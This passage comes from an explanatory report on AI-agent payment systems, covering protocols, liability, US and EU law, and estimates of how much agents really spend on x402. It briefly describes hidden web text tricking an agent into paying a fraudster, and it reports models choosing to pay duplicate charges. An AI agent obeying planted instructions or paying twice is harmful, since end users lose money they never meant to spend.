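In the Lisbon case, an Intent Mandate could record "a refundable room, June 10 to 12, up to $150". This is narrower than a payment session, which would record only the $150 limit, but the guest still doesn't have to be awake when a room becomes available. The hard part is writing the conditions. A guest who forgets to mention the neighbourhood may get a room an hour from the city, and the mandate will show that the agent followed instructions.

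OpenAI and Stripe's Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP) handles each order as a checkout session on the merchant's system. According to Adyen, a payment company that supports ACP, the agent's platform starts the session with the items, the shopper and the delivery details, and the merchant recalculates the total whenever any of these changes. The shopper confirms the order in the chat, and the platform passes on a restricted payment token, like the one for card payments in MPP. ACP doesn't require the shopper to sign the order cryptographically, so in a dispute the merchant relies more on the platform's account of what the shopper confirmed.

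Visa and Mastercard announced card schemes for agents in April 2025. Mastercard Agent Pay replaces the card number with a token for a particular agent. In Visa Intelligent Commerce, cardholders authenticate themselves and set instructions, such as a spending limit, and Visa checks the agent's payment against those instructions. AWS customers could already combine Visa's scheme with AgentCore before the November checkout (Bharath and Zaman, 2025, *Introducing Visa Intelligent Commerce on AWS*).

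| Scheme | What the buyer approves | What limits the agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AgentCore payment session | A budget | AWS's count of payments |
| November checkout | Exact items and total | The buyer's signature |
| AP2 | Exact items, or conditions for a later purchase | Signed mandates |
| ACP | An order shown by the agent's platform | A token for one merchant and a maximum amount |
| Visa and Mastercard | Use of a card by an agent, within set limits | A card token and the network's checks |

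The card networks have also moved towards payments between programs. Mastercard launched a service in June that lets agents pay each other (PYMNTS, *Mastercard Enables AI Agents to Pay Each Other*, 2026). In September it announced a payment option for agents with Alchemy, the blockchain infrastructure company (PYMNTS, *Mastercard and Alchemy Partner to Enable Everyday Agentic Payments*, 2026). Merchants probably can't wait for a single standard to win. *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (PYMNTS, 2026) argues that none is likely to, which seems right, since a signed mandate and a card token do different jobs and a merchant can accept both.

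### A valid payment from an unknown buyer

When the research agent pays two cents for share prices, the seller can verify that a wallet signed the payment, but not who owns the wallet or whether that person knows about the purchase. The seller therefore can't distinguish an attacker's payment with stolen credentials from a legitimate one.

A seller of share prices has little reason to care who the buyer is, but a hotel needs the guest's name, a wine shop needs the buyer's age, and a ticket seller with a limit of four per person needs to know whether ten wallets belong to one person. A seller can refund USDC to the wallet that paid without knowing who owns it. If someone asks for the refund at a different address, the seller should first ask them to prove they control the original wallet by signing a message with it.

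Web Bot Auth's signed requests identify the company that runs an agent, not the company's customer. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, published in October 2025, builds on the same kind of signature and lets an agent add information that a merchant can use to recognise the shopper.

*AI Agents Can Already Pay in Crypto* (Daodu, 2026) describes x401, a proposal from the Boston company Proof, as a way for a website to require verified identity before it approves a transaction. Proof checks the person behind the agent against a government ID and a biometric signature. That may be reasonable for opening a bank account, but a buyer making a one-cent web search would give the seller far more information than the purchase requires.

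### Why some sites refuse agents

Meta launched Muse, an agent that shops and fills in forms for its users, on September 8, 2026. Amazon blocked Muse from its shop two weeks later, according to Daodu, and now warns Muse users that access by an unauthorised agent violates its terms. Amazon complained that Meta hadn't notified it and that Muse didn't identify itself as an agent while browsing. Meta replied that Muse couldn't see passwords or payment methods and that users had to approve every transaction.

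Both companies may be right. Meta's approval step protects the user, but it happens inside Muse, where Amazon can't verify it. If a shopper later denied approving an order, Amazon would have only Meta's word that the shopper had approved it.

JPMorgan Chase has banned outside agents from its customers' accounts, citing similar concerns about identity and liability. A bank has the stronger case because a mistaken transfer can cost far more than a mistaken order. The bank may also have to repay it.

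Amazon also has a commercial reason to keep agents out. A shopper who sends an agent doesn't see Amazon's advertisements or recommendations, and the agent can compare prices elsewhere. PYMNTS's *Amazon Expands Shop Direct Catalog to Keep Shoppers Off AI Shopping Agents* (2026) reports that in October, Amazon expanded Shop Direct, which lists products from brands that don't sell on its site, to keep shoppers from turning to outside agents. Two weeks later, PYMNTS's *Amazon and Walmart Bring AI Agents Closer to the Purchase* (2026) described Amazon's plans to have agents shop for companies. So Amazon objects only to agents that other companies control and that enter without its agreement.

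A funded wallet and the end user's approval don't give an agent the right to use a website. Amazon argued this in court against Perplexity, which it sued in November 2025 over a browser whose agent shopped in customers' Amazon accounts with the customers' permission but without Amazon's. Developers who use AWS's payment software may therefore find that Amazon's own shop refuses their agents.

### One duplicate payment, by card and in USDC

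A consumer asks an agent to buy a $40 market report. The seller's reply gets lost, the agent's software tries again, and the consumer pays $80. BlockRun's benchmark showed that models also sometimes choose to pay a repeat charge. The outcome depends on whether the seller took two payments for one order or received two orders.

If the consumer paid by credit card and the seller charged twice for one order, the consumer can ask the seller for a $40 refund and, if that fails, dispute the charge with the card issuer. Under Regulation Z, which implements the US Truth in Lending Act, the consumer has 60 days from the first statement that shows the error to dispute it in writing. The issuer must resolve the dispute within two billing cycles and at most 90 days, and the consumer can withhold the $40 in the meantime. If the issuer agrees with the consumer, it can usually recover the money from the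 seller's bank through the card network, so the seller bears the loss.

If the agent placed two orders and the seller delivered two copies, the consumer has a weaker case. The seller did what the agent asked, and a digital report can't be returned unread. The issuer may reject the dispute, leaving the consumer to rely on the seller's refund policy.

With USDC, the difference between one order and two matters much less in practice, because only the seller can return the money either way.

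| | Credit card | USDC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Seller | Can refund the card | Can send $40 back in a new transfer |
| Card issuer or wallet provider | Can credit the buyer and dispute the charge | Can't reverse a settled transfer |
| AWS | Can't reverse the charge | Can't reverse the transfer |
| Circle | Not involved | Can freeze an address, which doesn't refund the buyer |
| Who loses $40 if the seller refuses to refund a double charge | Usually the seller, if the issuer upholds the dispute | The buyer, unless the developer compensates them |

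A developer can compensate end users for mistaken payments. The financial firm in AWS's pricing example makes 270,000 payments a month at about 83 cents each. If one payment in a thousand were a duplicate, refunding all of them would cost about $225 a month, less than many firms would spend disputing them with sellers. This works only for small purchases, because a developer who promised to refund every mistaken hotel booking would in effect be insuring users against much larger losses.

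### What the companies' terms say

The AWS Service Terms make the developer, as AWS's customer, "solely responsible for any transactions, disputes, or payments liability". AWS says that it isn't a party to any payment made through AgentCore payments and that the money doesn't pass through it. The developer must also put suitable safeguards in place, such as human approval, and make sure that transactions are accurate and authorised.

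The customer in these terms is the AWS account holder, normally the developer. An end user who loses money has no contract with AWS and would have to complain to the developer. AWS added these clauses with the preview in May. In September it removed the word "Preview" from the heading and changed nothing else of substance, according to ConductAtlas' *AWS Service Terms*. Developers therefore got no more protection against payment errors when the service became generally available.

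AWS can also limit the size, frequency or volume of payments at any time. It can stop supporting a wallet provider too, and promises to give notice of that only "where practicable", so a developer who offers only one wallet could lose the ability to make payments at short notice.

Privy's *Developer terms of service* (2025) require developers who can sign for their users to obtain the necessary consents. If the user doesn't have ultimate control of the wallet, the developer must also explain clearly and accurately how delegation works and who can sign. Developers must defend Privy and cover its losses if anyone makes a claim over a delegation they set up, even if they weren't careless. So if a thief emptied a user's wallet through delegated signing and the user sued Privy, Privy could require the developer to cover its losses.

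In its agreement for customers in Singapore, Coinbase warns that recorded transactions are irreversible, even "if such transactions are unintended or unauthorised". This is true elsewhere too, because of how blockchains work. Under Coinbase's terms for US individuals who reach its services through another company's app, that company is solely responsible for the app, customer service and its relationship with the user. Those terms may not cover wallets in AgentCore payments, but they divide responsibility the same way AWS and Privy do.

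In its terms for a different self-custodial wallet, Stripe (2026) says it can't reverse or cancel a user's transactions. Base's *Terms of Service* make wallet holders fully responsible for everything signed with their private key. An end user who pays on Base has therefore accepted responsibility for signatures that an agent's software requested.

Beyond these contracts, the developer may promise refunds in its own terms with the end user, and some legal rights apply regardless of any contract. For example, consumers can't waive their protections under the US Electronic Fund Transfer Act.

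### US law on unauthorised payments

The Electronic Fund Transfer Act and its implementing rule, Regulation E, protect consumers when someone takes money from their account without permission. If a thief uses a lost or stolen debit card and the consumer reports the loss within two business days, the consumer is liable for at most $50 and the bank bears the rest. The limit rises to $500 for a later report, and consumers who don't report a theft shown on their statement within 60 days can lose everything taken after that.

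These rules protect personal accounts, so a company whose agent buys market data can't use them. Even for a consumer, two questions are open.

#### Whether the rules cover a stablecoin wallet

Regulation E covers transfers of "funds" from a consumer's account. In January 2025, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed interpreting the regulation to cover stablecoins and some digital wallets, but withdrew the proposal in May 2025. The withdrawal didn't change the underlying statute, so courts still have to interpret it.

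In *Rider v. Uphold HQ* (2023), a federal court in New York held that cryptocurrency can count as "funds". The same court rejected a similar claim that year in *Yuille v. Uphold HQ* because the customer had used the account to invest, not for personal or household purposes. An agent's wallet may be more likely to be covered than an investment account because its owner uses it to buy things.

Self-custody is the harder obstacle. Regulation E places duties on an institution that holds the consumer's account, or that issues a means of access and agrees to provide transfer services. A consumer could argue that Coinbase fits this description because it stores the key and signs on request. Coinbase could answer that the consumer owns the wallet and can export the key, so Coinbase holds no account. The consumer's argument fits what happens when an agent pays, although Coinbase's is consistent with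 how it describes the product.

#### Whether the agent's payment was unauthorised

Under the official commentary on Regulation E, a consumer who gives someone access to an account is fully liable if that person spends more than agreed. This liability lasts until the consumer tells the bank that the person no longer has permission. The commentary gives family members and co-workers as examples, but the same reasoning would make the end user bear the cost when an agent buys the same report twice.

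The regulation uses "person" to mean people and organisations, so a program isn't one. This probably doesn't help the end user. If the developer counts as the person with access, the commentary applies, and if the agent is only the end user's tool, the end user made the payment.

Liability is harder to settle when hidden text on a web page tricks an agent into paying a fraudster. The end user can argue that the fraudster initiated the payment without authority, because Regulation E treats a transfer as unauthorised if someone obtained the means of access through fraud. The wallet company can argue that the fraudster never obtained the means of access, because the end user's authorised agent made the payment. Both readings are plausible. A court might be more sympathetic to an end user who had set a narrow limit than to one who had let the agent spend freely.

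### US law on contracts made by software

An end user usually can't get out of a purchase on the grounds that no human agreed to it. Under the federal E-SIGN Act, a contract isn't invalid solely because an electronic agent helped to form it, provided that the law attributes the agent's action to the person bound by the contract. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which every state except New York has adopted, also allows two electronic agents to form a contract even if no individual knew of the agents' actions or reviewed the terms.

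The uniform act was completed in 1999 with simpler programs in mind. Its comments say that whoever uses a tool is generally responsible for the results, because a tool has no will of its own. They also say that artificial intelligence might one day produce agents that act autonomously, and they leave courts free to take that into account. So far, treating the agent as a tool gives the clearer answer, which is that the end user has to pay for what the agent ordered.

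One rule in the uniform act might help with a duplicate order. An individual who makes a mistake while dealing with someone else's automated system can cancel the transaction if the system gave them no chance to correct the mistake. They must act promptly and must not have benefited from what they received.

An end user could argue that the agent's mistake is theirs because it acts for them, and that the seller's server took the money without asking for confirmation. The seller could argue that the rule covers only mistakes made by people, such as typing 11 instead of 1, and that ordinary contract law applies when one program buys from another. The wording favours the seller because it refers to an error "made by the individual". Even if the end user won that point, they would have

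 to deal with the fact that an agent that had already used the share prices had benefited from them. The November checkout makes this rule less relevant because the end user can correct the order before approving it.

### Stablecoin law and licences

The GENIUS Act, which became US law on July 18, 2025, regulates the companies that issue stablecoins. It takes effect no later than January 18, 2027. Issuers must hold reserves worth at least as much as their tokens, publish a procedure for redeeming them, and be able to freeze tokens when a lawful order requires it. If an issuer goes bankrupt, token holders have priority over its other creditors.

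The act gave regulators one year to write implementing rules. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation published a proposal in December 2025 on how banks could apply to issue stablecoins, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency followed in February 2026 with a broader one on reserves, redemption and custody. Neither proposal addresses a buyer who paid the wrong seller. The act makes it more likely that one USDC stays worth a dollar, but that doesn't return the extra $40 to an end user who made a $40 payment twice.

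Its custody rules also exclude companies that only supply hardware or software for people to hold their own tokens. It isn't clear whether this exclusion covers a developer with delegated signing. The developer may also need a licence as a money transmitter. Under guidance from FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial-crime agency, that depends partly on who owns the money and whether the intermediary has "total independent control" over it. Delegated signing seems to give the developer some control, but not total control, because the end user can cancel it or withdraw the tokens at any time.

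Privy's terms don't guarantee that delegated signing will count as self-custodial from the developer's side, and AWS tells customers to obtain any licence their use requires. A developer who lets strangers fund wallets and delegate spending should get legal advice before launch, because the software works the same whether or not the developer needs a licence.

### European rules

The EU's second Payment Services Directive (PSD2) comes closer to requiring approval of each purchase. When a buyer makes an electronic payment online, the payment company normally has to verify them with two separate factors, such as a phone and a fingerprint. The verification must be specific to the amount and the recipient, so a change from €45 to €49 would require the buyer to verify again. It doesn't have to cover the items, so a November checkout approval is more specific than PSD2 requires.

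Standing budgets fit less well. Payment companies can skip verification for online payments of up to €30 until the payments since the last check exceed either €100 in total or five in number, whichever limit the company chooses. Under the €100 limit, an agent could make 10,000 one-cent purchases between checks. Under the five-payment limit, the end user would have to return to verify every few purchases, which would make an agent that buys fifty answers from fifty sellers nearly useless. Other exceptions, such as the one for recipients the buyer has approved as trusted, don't suit an agent that finds new sellers during a task.

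PSD2 also generally requires the payment company to refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day. The buyer usually bears at most €50 of a loss from a stolen card or similar device, unless they acted fraudulently or with gross negligence. The company can't prove that the buyer authorised a payment merely by showing that someone used the buyer's card or login. That would matter if end users denied authorising purchases their agents made, although a court would probably treat a purchase within an agreed budget as authorised.

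The EU's crypto-asset law, MiCA, classifies a stablecoin tied to a single official currency as electronic money. Holders can redeem it with the issuer at face value at any time. EU law therefore treats USDC more like ordinary money than US law does. In June 2025, the European Banking Authority advised national regulators to treat some transfers of these stablecoins by crypto companies as payment services, and to require a payment services licence for them from March 2, 2026.

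Whether an end user in Paris gets these protections again depends on who controls the wallet. According to MiCA's introduction, companies that only provide hardware or software for self-custodial wallets are outside its scope. Coinbase and Privy could rely on this, since the end user owns the wallet. But MiCA defines custody to include controlling a client's "means of access" to crypto-assets, and a developer who can sign alone arguably has that control. If the wallet counts as self-custodial, an end user whose wallet is emptied by an agent has no payment company to ask for a refund. If the developer counts as having custody, it may be running a regulated business, and would owe the end user compensation for tokens lost through its own failures.

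## How much agents pay in practice

A payment is good evidence that agents have adopted this way of paying if an agent made it, the seller was independent of the buyer, and the buyer wanted what was for sale. The research agent's two-cent purchase of share prices meets all three conditions. Three other kinds of payment look the same on the blockchain but fail at least one condition: a payment by a scheduled script, which no model chose to make; a seller's test of its own API from a second wallet; and a payment that someone makes only to push a service up a popularity ranking.

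Estimates of agents' blockchain payments up to April 2026 range from $15 million to $73 million, and even the lower figure may overstate what agents bought.

### What the blockchain doesn't record

A payment on Base leaves a public record of the payer, the recipient, the amount, the time and the address that submitted it. The HTTP 402 exchange happens off-chain, so nothing in that record marks the transfer as an x402 payment. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, a July 2026 study by four of the researchers who tested x402's security, therefore counted a USDC transfer as an x402 payment if the payer had signed an EIP-3009 authorisation and one of 30 known facilitators had submitted it.

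Requiring both conditions greatly lowers the total. Between September 17, 2025 and June 23, 2026, transfers with EIP-3009 authorisations on Base came to $772.1 million, for all purposes. The addresses that submit such transfers sent $42.3 billion in USDC in total, mostly unrelated to x402. Only $44.1 million met both conditions, so counting everything those addresses sent would give a figure nearly a thousand times as large.

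The record also doesn't show whether an agent or a simple script made the payment, or who owns the wallets at either end. One person can create thousands of wallets for free. An honest agent that buys one-cent data all day makes identical payments without stopping, which is the same pattern that investigators of fake trading on exchanges look for. Even a shared source of funds proves little, because a company may fund many agents' wallets.

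The researchers therefore traced where the money went after each sale. If it went back to whoever had funded the buyers, the payments weren't sales to strangers.

### Sorting 136.7 million payments

Over the 280 days, the study counted 136.7 million x402 payments on Base. To find related wallets, the researchers looked for those that had received money from the same source, as long as that source funded almost nobody else. This keeps customers of a large exchange from looking like one group. They also linked batches of wallets whose addresses shared an improbable pattern. They then sorted every payment into one of three tiers:

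| Tier | What the records show | Share of payments | Value | Average payment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fictitious | A wallet paid itself, or the money never left a closed group | 21.2% | $23.9 million | 82 cents |
| Internal | Payer and recipient belong to one linked group, but some money leaves it | 63.8% | $7.4 million | 9 cents |
| Unattributed | The researchers found no link between payer and recipient | 15.0% | $12.8 million | 63 cents |

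Three wallets made nearly all of the fictitious payments. Over about two weeks in November 2025, they paid themselves 27.1 million times, then stopped within two seconds of each other.

The largest linked group belongs to lnpay, which advertises a payment gateway. A funder put in $10,000 and gave 337 wallets $40 or $50 each. These wallets made 31.6 million payments to a single lnpay address, averaging 1.3 cents, and 98% of the money went back to the funder. The exercise cost $6,917, or about a fiftieth of a cent per payment. Viewed alone, the payments would look like hundreds of buyers paying about a cent each time, which is what x402 is meant to make possible.

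These 31.6 million transfers within one group are not evidence of 31.6 million sales, though some may reflect purchases by real customers that lnpay handles through its own wallets. The researchers make no claim about intent, so they call the payments internal rather than fake.

Together, the first two tiers make up 85% of payments. The figure depends on how well the researchers linked the wallets, and for some groups the only evidence was a shared funder. If all of those groups were independent buyers, the share would fall to 72%.

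#### How much could be genuine

The study estimates the value of independent payments at between $187,861 and $20.3 million. The lower figure covers payments from unlinked wallets to sellers in Coinbase's catalogue. The upper figure covers all payments that aren't provably fictitious, including internal payments. A more sensible ceiling for sales between separate parties is $12.8 million, which excludes the internal payments.

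The lower figure could be too high or too low, because a seller who tests a service with a separately funded wallet would be counted as an independent buyer, and genuine sellers outside the catalogue would be left out. Neither end of the range shows how much of the money came from agents.

The researchers tried to classify the unlinked payers by their behaviour. Seven people labelled a sample of 500 payers as independent or not, and the researchers trained three statistical models on the 438 clear cases. A majority of the models classed 88% of the 457,400 unlinked payers as artificial. This is weak evidence because the models' balanced accuracy on the labelled payers was only about 80%, and the labellers may have mistaken real agents for scripts.

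More encouragingly, most payers of catalogue services outside any linked group had a clear daily rhythm, whereas payers in the first two tiers were active almost evenly around the clock. A daily rhythm is what one would expect if people start the tasks and agents or scripts then make the purchases.

### Why it is cheap to inflate the count

The facilitator pays the blockchain fee, so an operator who moves money between its own wallets can make millions of payments at almost no cost. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* estimates that the fees for all 136.7 million payments came to about $355,583, based on 39 receipts from a single day in June. When the researchers sampled 612 receipts from the whole period, they got $142,996, which is probably closer because fees were lower during the busiest months. Wang and colleagues put the fees for 91.5 million payments on Base in late 2025 at $145,400.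 All three estimates come to between a tenth and about a quarter of a cent per payment.

Operators have reasons to do this. Public rankings such as the one on x402scan sort services by number of payments, and some projects cite high payment counts to promote their own tokens.

Coinbase began charging for settlement on January 1, 2026. The largest lasting fall in the data, about 684,000 payments a day, began the same day. The fee of a tenth of a cent per payment would hardly deter a seller who charges two cents for a share price. But on lnpay's 31.6 million payments it would come to about $31,600, more than four times the total value of those payments. The fee may not explain the whole fall, because some large operators also wound down later in January.

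The number of payers fell from 175,234 in October 2025 to 14,581 in January, which is harder to reconcile with growing demand. Over the same period, the average payer went from making 23 payments a month to 832. Even the October rush had little to do with agents buying services, since it followed the launch of PING, a token that people could get by making a small x402 payment.

### What sellers in the catalogue earn

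In June 2026, the researchers found 25,163 listings in Coinbase's Bazaar that accepted payment on Base and checked who was behind them:

| | Number |
| --- | --- |
| Listings | 25,163 |
| Different addresses receiving the money | 811 |
| Addresses that had ever received a payment | 624 |
| Addresses that had earned at least $10 | 249 |
| Addresses that had earned at least $100 | 97 |

Two addresses accounted for 77% of the listings and had together earned about $2,234. Among the 624 that had received any money, median earnings were $3.96, which a seller could reach by testing its own service a few times. A large number of listings therefore doesn't mean an agent has thousands of active sellers to choose from.

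The researchers also sent one request to each of the 910 web hosts in these listings. Of these, 474 (52%) replied with a working demand for payment, 331 answered without asking for payment, and 105 didn't answer. The test used only GET requests, the kind a browser sends to read a page. A working API that accepts only submitted data could fail this test, so the true share of live services may be higher.

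Few sellers use "upto", the scheme for billing by actual use. The study's data includes 259 "upto" listings, 185 of them from one address that had never received a payment. The 11 addresses offering the scheme had earned $1,040.63 in total, some of it from fixed-price sales. The study's main count probably leaves out "upto" payments because they go through Permit2, but earnings this small suggest the count isn't missing much. The data ends two months before AWS began supporting the scheme.

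### Why other totals differ

In *Who's Actually Paying?* (2026), Noah Hodge of the blockchain-analysis company TRM Labs tried to estimate how much of the money paid through x402 comes from agents. Hodge started with the $52.7 million paid since May 2025, then removed wallets that paid themselves, bulk flows from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers, which left $25.6 million.

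Hodge then uses two tests to identify agents among the payers. The looser test counts a payer as an agent if its payments average less than a dollar and vary in size. The stricter one also requires activity over several months, and either an entry in a public registry of agents or payments to more than one seller. By these tests, agents made between 0.6% and 7.5% of the remaining payments by value, or roughly $154,000 to $1.9 million over more than a year. In 2026 they spent about $5,000 to $11,000 a month.

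These percentages could be too high or too low. Hodge acknowledges that an agent that always pays the same seller two cents fails even the looser test. An agent that books hotel rooms also fails, and a script that pays varying prices can pass. The earlier screens also let through some linked wallets. By Hodge's description, they would count lnpay's 337 wallets as more than ten buyers.

Visa and the data company Artemis counted $15.0 million in x402 payments up to April 21, 2026. This total excludes the test payments and wash trades that Artemis identified. (In a wash trade, someone trades with themselves to fake activity.) The report came out on July 15, according to The Block's *Visa says stablecoins will power micro-commerce in AI agentic economy* (2026), so its figures were already almost three months old. The Defiant's *Visa's Sheffield Pegs Adjusted x402 Volume at $19M* gives a higher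 adjusted total of $19 million from the same two companies and attributes around 90% of the spending to about 4,000 wallets. That averages roughly $4,300 per wallet.

According to Four Pillars, Artemis doesn't publish its filter's full rules because projects could use them to avoid detection. This is a reasonable precaution, but outsiders can't check the adjusted totals as a result.

The highest total is an estimate by Keyrock, a cryptocurrency trading firm, that agents made $73 million in payments between May 2025 and April 2026 (cited in OpenZeppelin, 2026). Wang and colleagues counted payments in late 2025 without trying to remove artificial ones, so their figure includes the payments that wallets made to themselves in November. Chainalysis, another blockchain-analysis company, published a count in October 2026. FintecDaily's *1.38 亿笔链上支付之后，AI Agent 到底在买什么？* (2026) gives Chainalysis's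 totals for all blockchains.

| Source | Period | Blockchains | Removed | Payments | Value | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenZeppelin, citing Keyrock | May 2025 to April 2026 | Not specified | Not specified | 176 million | $73 million | 41 cents |
| Hodge | From May 2025, published September 2026 | Base, Solana, Polygon | Nothing | 198.9 million | $52.7 million | 26 cents |
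| Hodge, after screening | Same | Same | Self-payments, bulk flows, sellers with few buyers | – | $25.6 million | – |
| FintecDaily, citing Chainalysis | To September 2026 | Base, Solana and others | Not specified | Over 165 million | Over $50 million | About 30 cents |
| *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* | September 2025 to June 2026 | Base | Nothing | 136.7 million | $44.1 million | 32 cents |
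| Same study | Same | Solana | Nothing | 49.5 million | $9.0 million | 18 cents |
| Same study, unattributed tier | Same | Base | Fictitious and internal payments | 20.5 million | $12.8 million | 63 cents |
| Visa and Artemis | May 2025 to April 2026 | Mostly Base, Solana, Polygon | Wash trades and tests | 109.6 million | $15.0 million | 14 cents |
| Wang and colleagues | October to December 2025 | Base, Solana | Nothing | 119.7 million | – | – |

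The unfiltered totals from Hodge and the July study are both about $53 million for Base and Solana combined. Most of the disagreement is over which payments to remove. Artemis keeps 109.6 million payments across all chains, while the July study finds only 20.5 million on Base that aren't internal or fictitious. Their dollar totals are still fairly similar because the internal payments are numerous but small.

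Old figures are also reported as current. *The honest number behind AI agent payments* (Levine) compared three estimates for what was supposed to be the same 30 days: $24 million from the x402 project's website, $3 million from the data company Allium and $1.6 million after Artemis's filter. On July 30, 2026, *Half of x402's Transaction Volume Is Artificial* (Vaughn, 2026) still gave the $24 million as the latest 30-day figure, along with 75 million payments. No month in 2026 had come near 75 million payments, but November 2025 is a much closer match, with 64 million on Base alone. If the $24 million dates from then, Levine may have been comparing different months, which would explain part of the gap between the estimates.

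#### The average payment

Visa's total for x402 works out to an average of about 14 cents across 109.6 million payments. Visa also says that the average payment on both x402 and MPP is a fraction of a cent, but at that average the x402 payments would have totaled less than $1.1 million.

Visa may have meant a typical payment, since a few large ones can raise the average a lot. Most x402 payments were micropayments, but larger payments made up most of the value. Chainalysis found that over 87% of payments on Base were for less than 10 cents, according to Grigera Naón's *AI agents are on a shopping spree* (2026). An earlier Chainalysis report found that payments of $1 or more made up 95% of the value, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Chainalysis Shares Insights on Agentic Payments Reaching Key Milestone*.

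#### MPP

There is much less data on MPP. Visa counted roughly 115,000 payments totaling about $25,000 in the first few weeks after MPP launched in March 2026, an average of 22 cents each. By June the average had fallen to about 9 cents, compared with 11 cents for x402, according to Crypto News Navigator's *Agentic payments surge to the highest level in 3 months*.

Blockchain data can't give a full picture of MPP because the protocol also supports cards. Dune's *Agentic Payments*, a guide to one widely used dataset, says the dataset covers only MPP payments on Tempo's blockchain. Card payments that agents made through MPP would be missing from it.

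### The case for growth

Some people who accept that the current totals are small still expect rapid growth. Levine, an investment partner at the venture capital firm a16z crypto, describes sales teams whose agents buy contact details for pennies through a service called StableEnrich. The teams want leads and don't care about cryptocurrency. Such purchases are closer to real adoption than most payments in the totals, but Levine doesn't say how many there are.

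About 250 days after x402 launched, Four Pillars reported that the share of artificial payments had fallen from around 90% to between 20% and 30%, by Artemis's measure. That share can fall without any growth in genuine payments if the people making artificial ones stop. The three wallets that paid themselves stopped in November, lnpay's activity faded after December, and the number of payers was still shrinking in January.

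The July study found that one facilitator, Dexter, handled 68% of x402 payments on Solana. One recipient received 65% of all payments on Solana, and a single source had first funded 57% of the payers. This looks more like one or two large operators than a market. Four Pillars also saw the rise of Dexter and another facilitator, PayAI, as a sign that agents were starting to hire each other, but these figures make that doubtful.

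Chainalysis has the most detailed evidence for growth. In late 2025, the median new wallet held money for 73 days before paying for anything. By the third quarter of 2026, this had fallen to 18 minutes, and about 90% of qualifying active wallets received more money within 30 days. Eric Jardine, its head of research, told Grigera Naón that growth was likely to be exponential, because more activity attracts more users. The figures suggest that people are using wallets for ongoing work, but a program that tops up its own wallets and spends from them at once would produce the same pattern. In one linked group in the July study, the money returned to the funding address 16 seconds after that address had funded a payer.

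Model output is the largest category of spending, followed by data and search, according to FintecDaily's account of the Chainalysis report. This matches the uses AWS's customers describe and is more promising than the token launches of late 2025. However, the categories describe what sellers offer, so they still don't show that the buyers were independent.

The number of sellers will probably grow too, now that AWS and Cloudflare let website owners charge agents without writing payment software. Large companies have joined the x402 Foundation, and Levine argues that they are betting on a time when agents do most of the buying. Their membership is good evidence of what they expect, but it costs them little compared with their other investments and doesn't require them to have any customers who pay this way.

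Growth could also become harder to see if agents switch to x402's "batch-settlement" scheme or to MPP sessions. Both combine many purchases into one blockchain transaction, so the number of transactions could fall while agents buy more.

### The figures since August

x402 had 8.7 million payments in the week of August 17, 2026, its highest weekly count of the year, according to Cryptopolitan's *AI agents have started paying each other more often*. That was up from fewer than a million a week in March. The August payments totaled $367,950, or about 4 cents each. The record week, in November 2025, had 20.1 million payments worth just over $10 million.

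According to Cryptopolitan, the recovery began in June. The July study found that a single payer-recipient pair on Base had added about 395,000 payments a day from June 9, or about 2.8 million a week. If the pair was still active in the August week, it could have made about two-thirds of Base's 4.2 million payments.

The latest figures come from small trackers and are less reliable. In the 30 days to October 12, buyers on Base paid $32,900 to sellers in a catalogue, according to x402intel's *What is the latest verifiable floor for x402 settlement activity?* (2026). This total averages about $5.85 for each of 5,620 buyers and may include sellers paying themselves. The same page cites an outside estimate of $1.24 million for all payments through facilitators.

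x402intel's *New on-chain record* (2026) reported that the number of buyers had reached 16,000 by November 20, up from a previous record of 13,000. The jump from October is so large that the counts may cover different periods. In late October, ASPERN's *Agent-rail traffic, day by day* reported that 446 addresses made 87% of the agent payments that it tracked. About half of the 39,843 addresses that had ever paid did so only once, and ASPERN could match just 584 of them to a known agent.

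### AgentCore's own share

None of these measurements separates AgentCore payments from other x402 traffic. When an agent pays from a Coinbase wallet through AWS, the blockchain records the wallet, the seller and the facilitator, but not which company's software requested the signature. AWS can count the payments its service handles, but in its May and August announcements it named customers without saying how much their agents spent.

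One of those customers, Heurist, appears in the July study as a facilitator, which processes payments for sellers. It submitted 8.0 million payments on Base worth a total of $30,076, an average of less than half a cent each. Because Heurist processed these payments for sellers, they don't show what its own research agent bought through AWS.

Most of the data is also too old. Visa's figures end 16 days before the AWS preview opened, and those from Wang and colleagues end in December 2025. The July study overlaps with the preview by 48 days and ends eight weeks before general availability. The busy week in August included the day AWS made the service generally available, but payments had been rising since June.

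In AWS's pricing example, a financial firm spends $225,000 a month on data through AgentCore payments. That would be 18% of the $1.24 million that went through x402 facilitators in the 30 days to October 12, and nearly seven times the amount that x402intel traced to catalogue sellers on Base. AWS probably had very few customers spending that much by mid-October, unless they paid mainly through MPP.
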